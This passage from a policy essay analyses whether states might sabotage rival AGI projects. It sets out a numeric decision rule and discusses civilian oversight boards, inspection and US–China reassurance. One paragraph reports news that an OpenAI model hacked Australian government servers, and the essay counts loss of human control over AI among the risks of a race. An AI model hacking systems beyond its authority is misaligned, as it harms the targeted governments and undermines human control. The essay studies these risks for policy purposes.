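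This is only a partial answer. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to become more accepting of sabotage as self-defence. That acceptance would make it easier for an agency to recommend sabotage, whatever the quality of the intelligence. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Snyder (2026) doubts that strategies for disrupting adversaries' cyber operations lead to lasting stability, although they may burden those adversaries.

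The two sides also disagree about red lines, the actions by a rival that would trigger an attack. Delaney worries that a country could increase its computing power so gradually that its rival never has a clear moment to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ambiguity can deter too, since no country has tested how large a cyberattack would provoke an American nuclear response. An unclear red line may well make a rival cautious, but it also lets a security agency argue that the rival has crossed it.

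Rendall and colleagues think an AI race carries three dangers: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI. Sabotaging a rival deals with the first danger but not necessarily the third, because the attacker may build an equally dangerous system.

Under the rule for sabotage, the danger from the attacker's own AI project can change the decision. In the earlier example, the possible loss was 100 units, and bombing worked nine times in ten but caused the attacker a loss of 70 units. Bombing made sense once p, the chance of the 100-unit loss, passed 78 per cent. Suppose 40 of those 100 units come from losing control of AI, and the attacker's own project would recreate that danger. A successful attack then saves only 60 units, and the threshold becomes 70 / (0.9 × 60), or about 130 per cent. Since p cannot exceed 100 per cent, bombing would never be worthwhile.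 An agency whose job is to watch foreign threats could easily leave its own country's project out of the calculation.

The race might also be less advanced than American officials assume. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which would lower p. They add that even a mistaken fear of a sudden shift in power could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

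### Keeping the decision with civilians

A president could get a second technical opinion from people who do not work for the agency proposing an attack. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that a future American government AGI project have a board of technical experts with legal authority to block important decisions. She also proposes a dissent channel in which worried employees can stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them.

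A similar board could examine claims about a foreign project. Its members would need to see the original intercepts, because the finished report alone would not have exposed the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship. They would also need reliable access to the president. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American alert system, set up in 1959, that in its first year cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 account, any official could write an alert, but only the NSA could send it on. If a warning system for AI worked the same way, the NSA could delay a message that disputed its own estimate.

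International inspection would give civilians another source of facts. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where AI chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Delaney mentions leaving data centres somewhat less secure instead, so that rivals can see what is happening inside. Agencies that exist to protect secrets would probably resist both.

Approval rules would have to work in an emergency. The players in Two Moonshots who wanted to bypass normal procedure also thought the government had little time, and a real president might agree with them. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) urge policymakers to establish a framework for decisions about AI-enabled cyberattacks, whose capabilities and timing are still uncertain. For attacks on AI projects, such a framework could let an agency spy without the president's approval but not plant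 destructive code. It would also have to settle who could call off an operation. In 1914 a telephone call to the telegraph office was enough to stop Russia's general mobilization, but malicious code may be impossible to recall once it starts to spread.

Leaders also need rehearsed alternatives, which the Kaiser lacked on 1 August 1914. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis and thought the United States had not done the work to produce one. Hastings-Woodhouse wants plans for several emergencies, including an adversary's development of AGI and the theft of an American model. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a study of cyber strategy, recommends exercises that vary the warning time and the risk of escalation. An exercise in which the warning later proves false would be especially useful because it would show who had asked to see the evidence.

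Some alternatives would not involve the rival's project. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make itself more resilient and preserve its leaders' options instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. In the rule for sabotage, resilience lowers L, the loss a rival's success would cause. But resilience takes years to build, so it would help only a president whose predecessors had invested in it.

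Hendrycks and Khoja prefer sabotage that escalates in steps, so that a president would not have to choose between doing nothing and bombing. But agencies would find the mildest steps easiest to recommend, and might present each further step as a minor extension of the last.

### Reassuring the other side

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could give its adversaries less reason to attack. It would have to convince them that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. The gains from breaking such a promise might grow larger than any penalty, so an aggressive government could make the promise and wait until it was worth breaking. The officials who made it might also leave office or change their minds.

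But an American promise could prevent an attack even if China only half believed it. China's leaders might doubt that AI could bring such dominance, that the United States was close to achieving it, or that Washington would use it against them. Suppose, for illustration, that they gave each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it held. Then p would be 12.5 per cent, above the 10 per cent threshold for cheap, reliable sabotage in the earlier example. If American promises led them to put the last chance at 30 per cent instead, p would fall to 7.5 per cent, and sabotage would no longer be worthwhile.

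Patell and Guest consider measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern AI systems, and changing personnel and war powers. Requiring Congress to approve any attack, for example, would reassure China and give American civilians another chance to refuse. Security agencies could unintentionally undermine that reassurance. If China found American hackers in a laboratory's network, its leaders would have good reason to doubt a president's promise of restraint, and might not care whether the president had known about the hacking.

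After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert linked the need for guard rails to news during the visit that an OpenAI model had hacked Australian government servers. If a similar incident occurred between China and the United States, a channel could help because each government could quickly say whether it had ordered the attack. It would be less useful if one side was deliberately building a system that the other considered intolerable.

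Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement included this. Even a written version would not specify which humans should decide, so a cyber commander acting on delegated authority would satisfy it as well as a president would.
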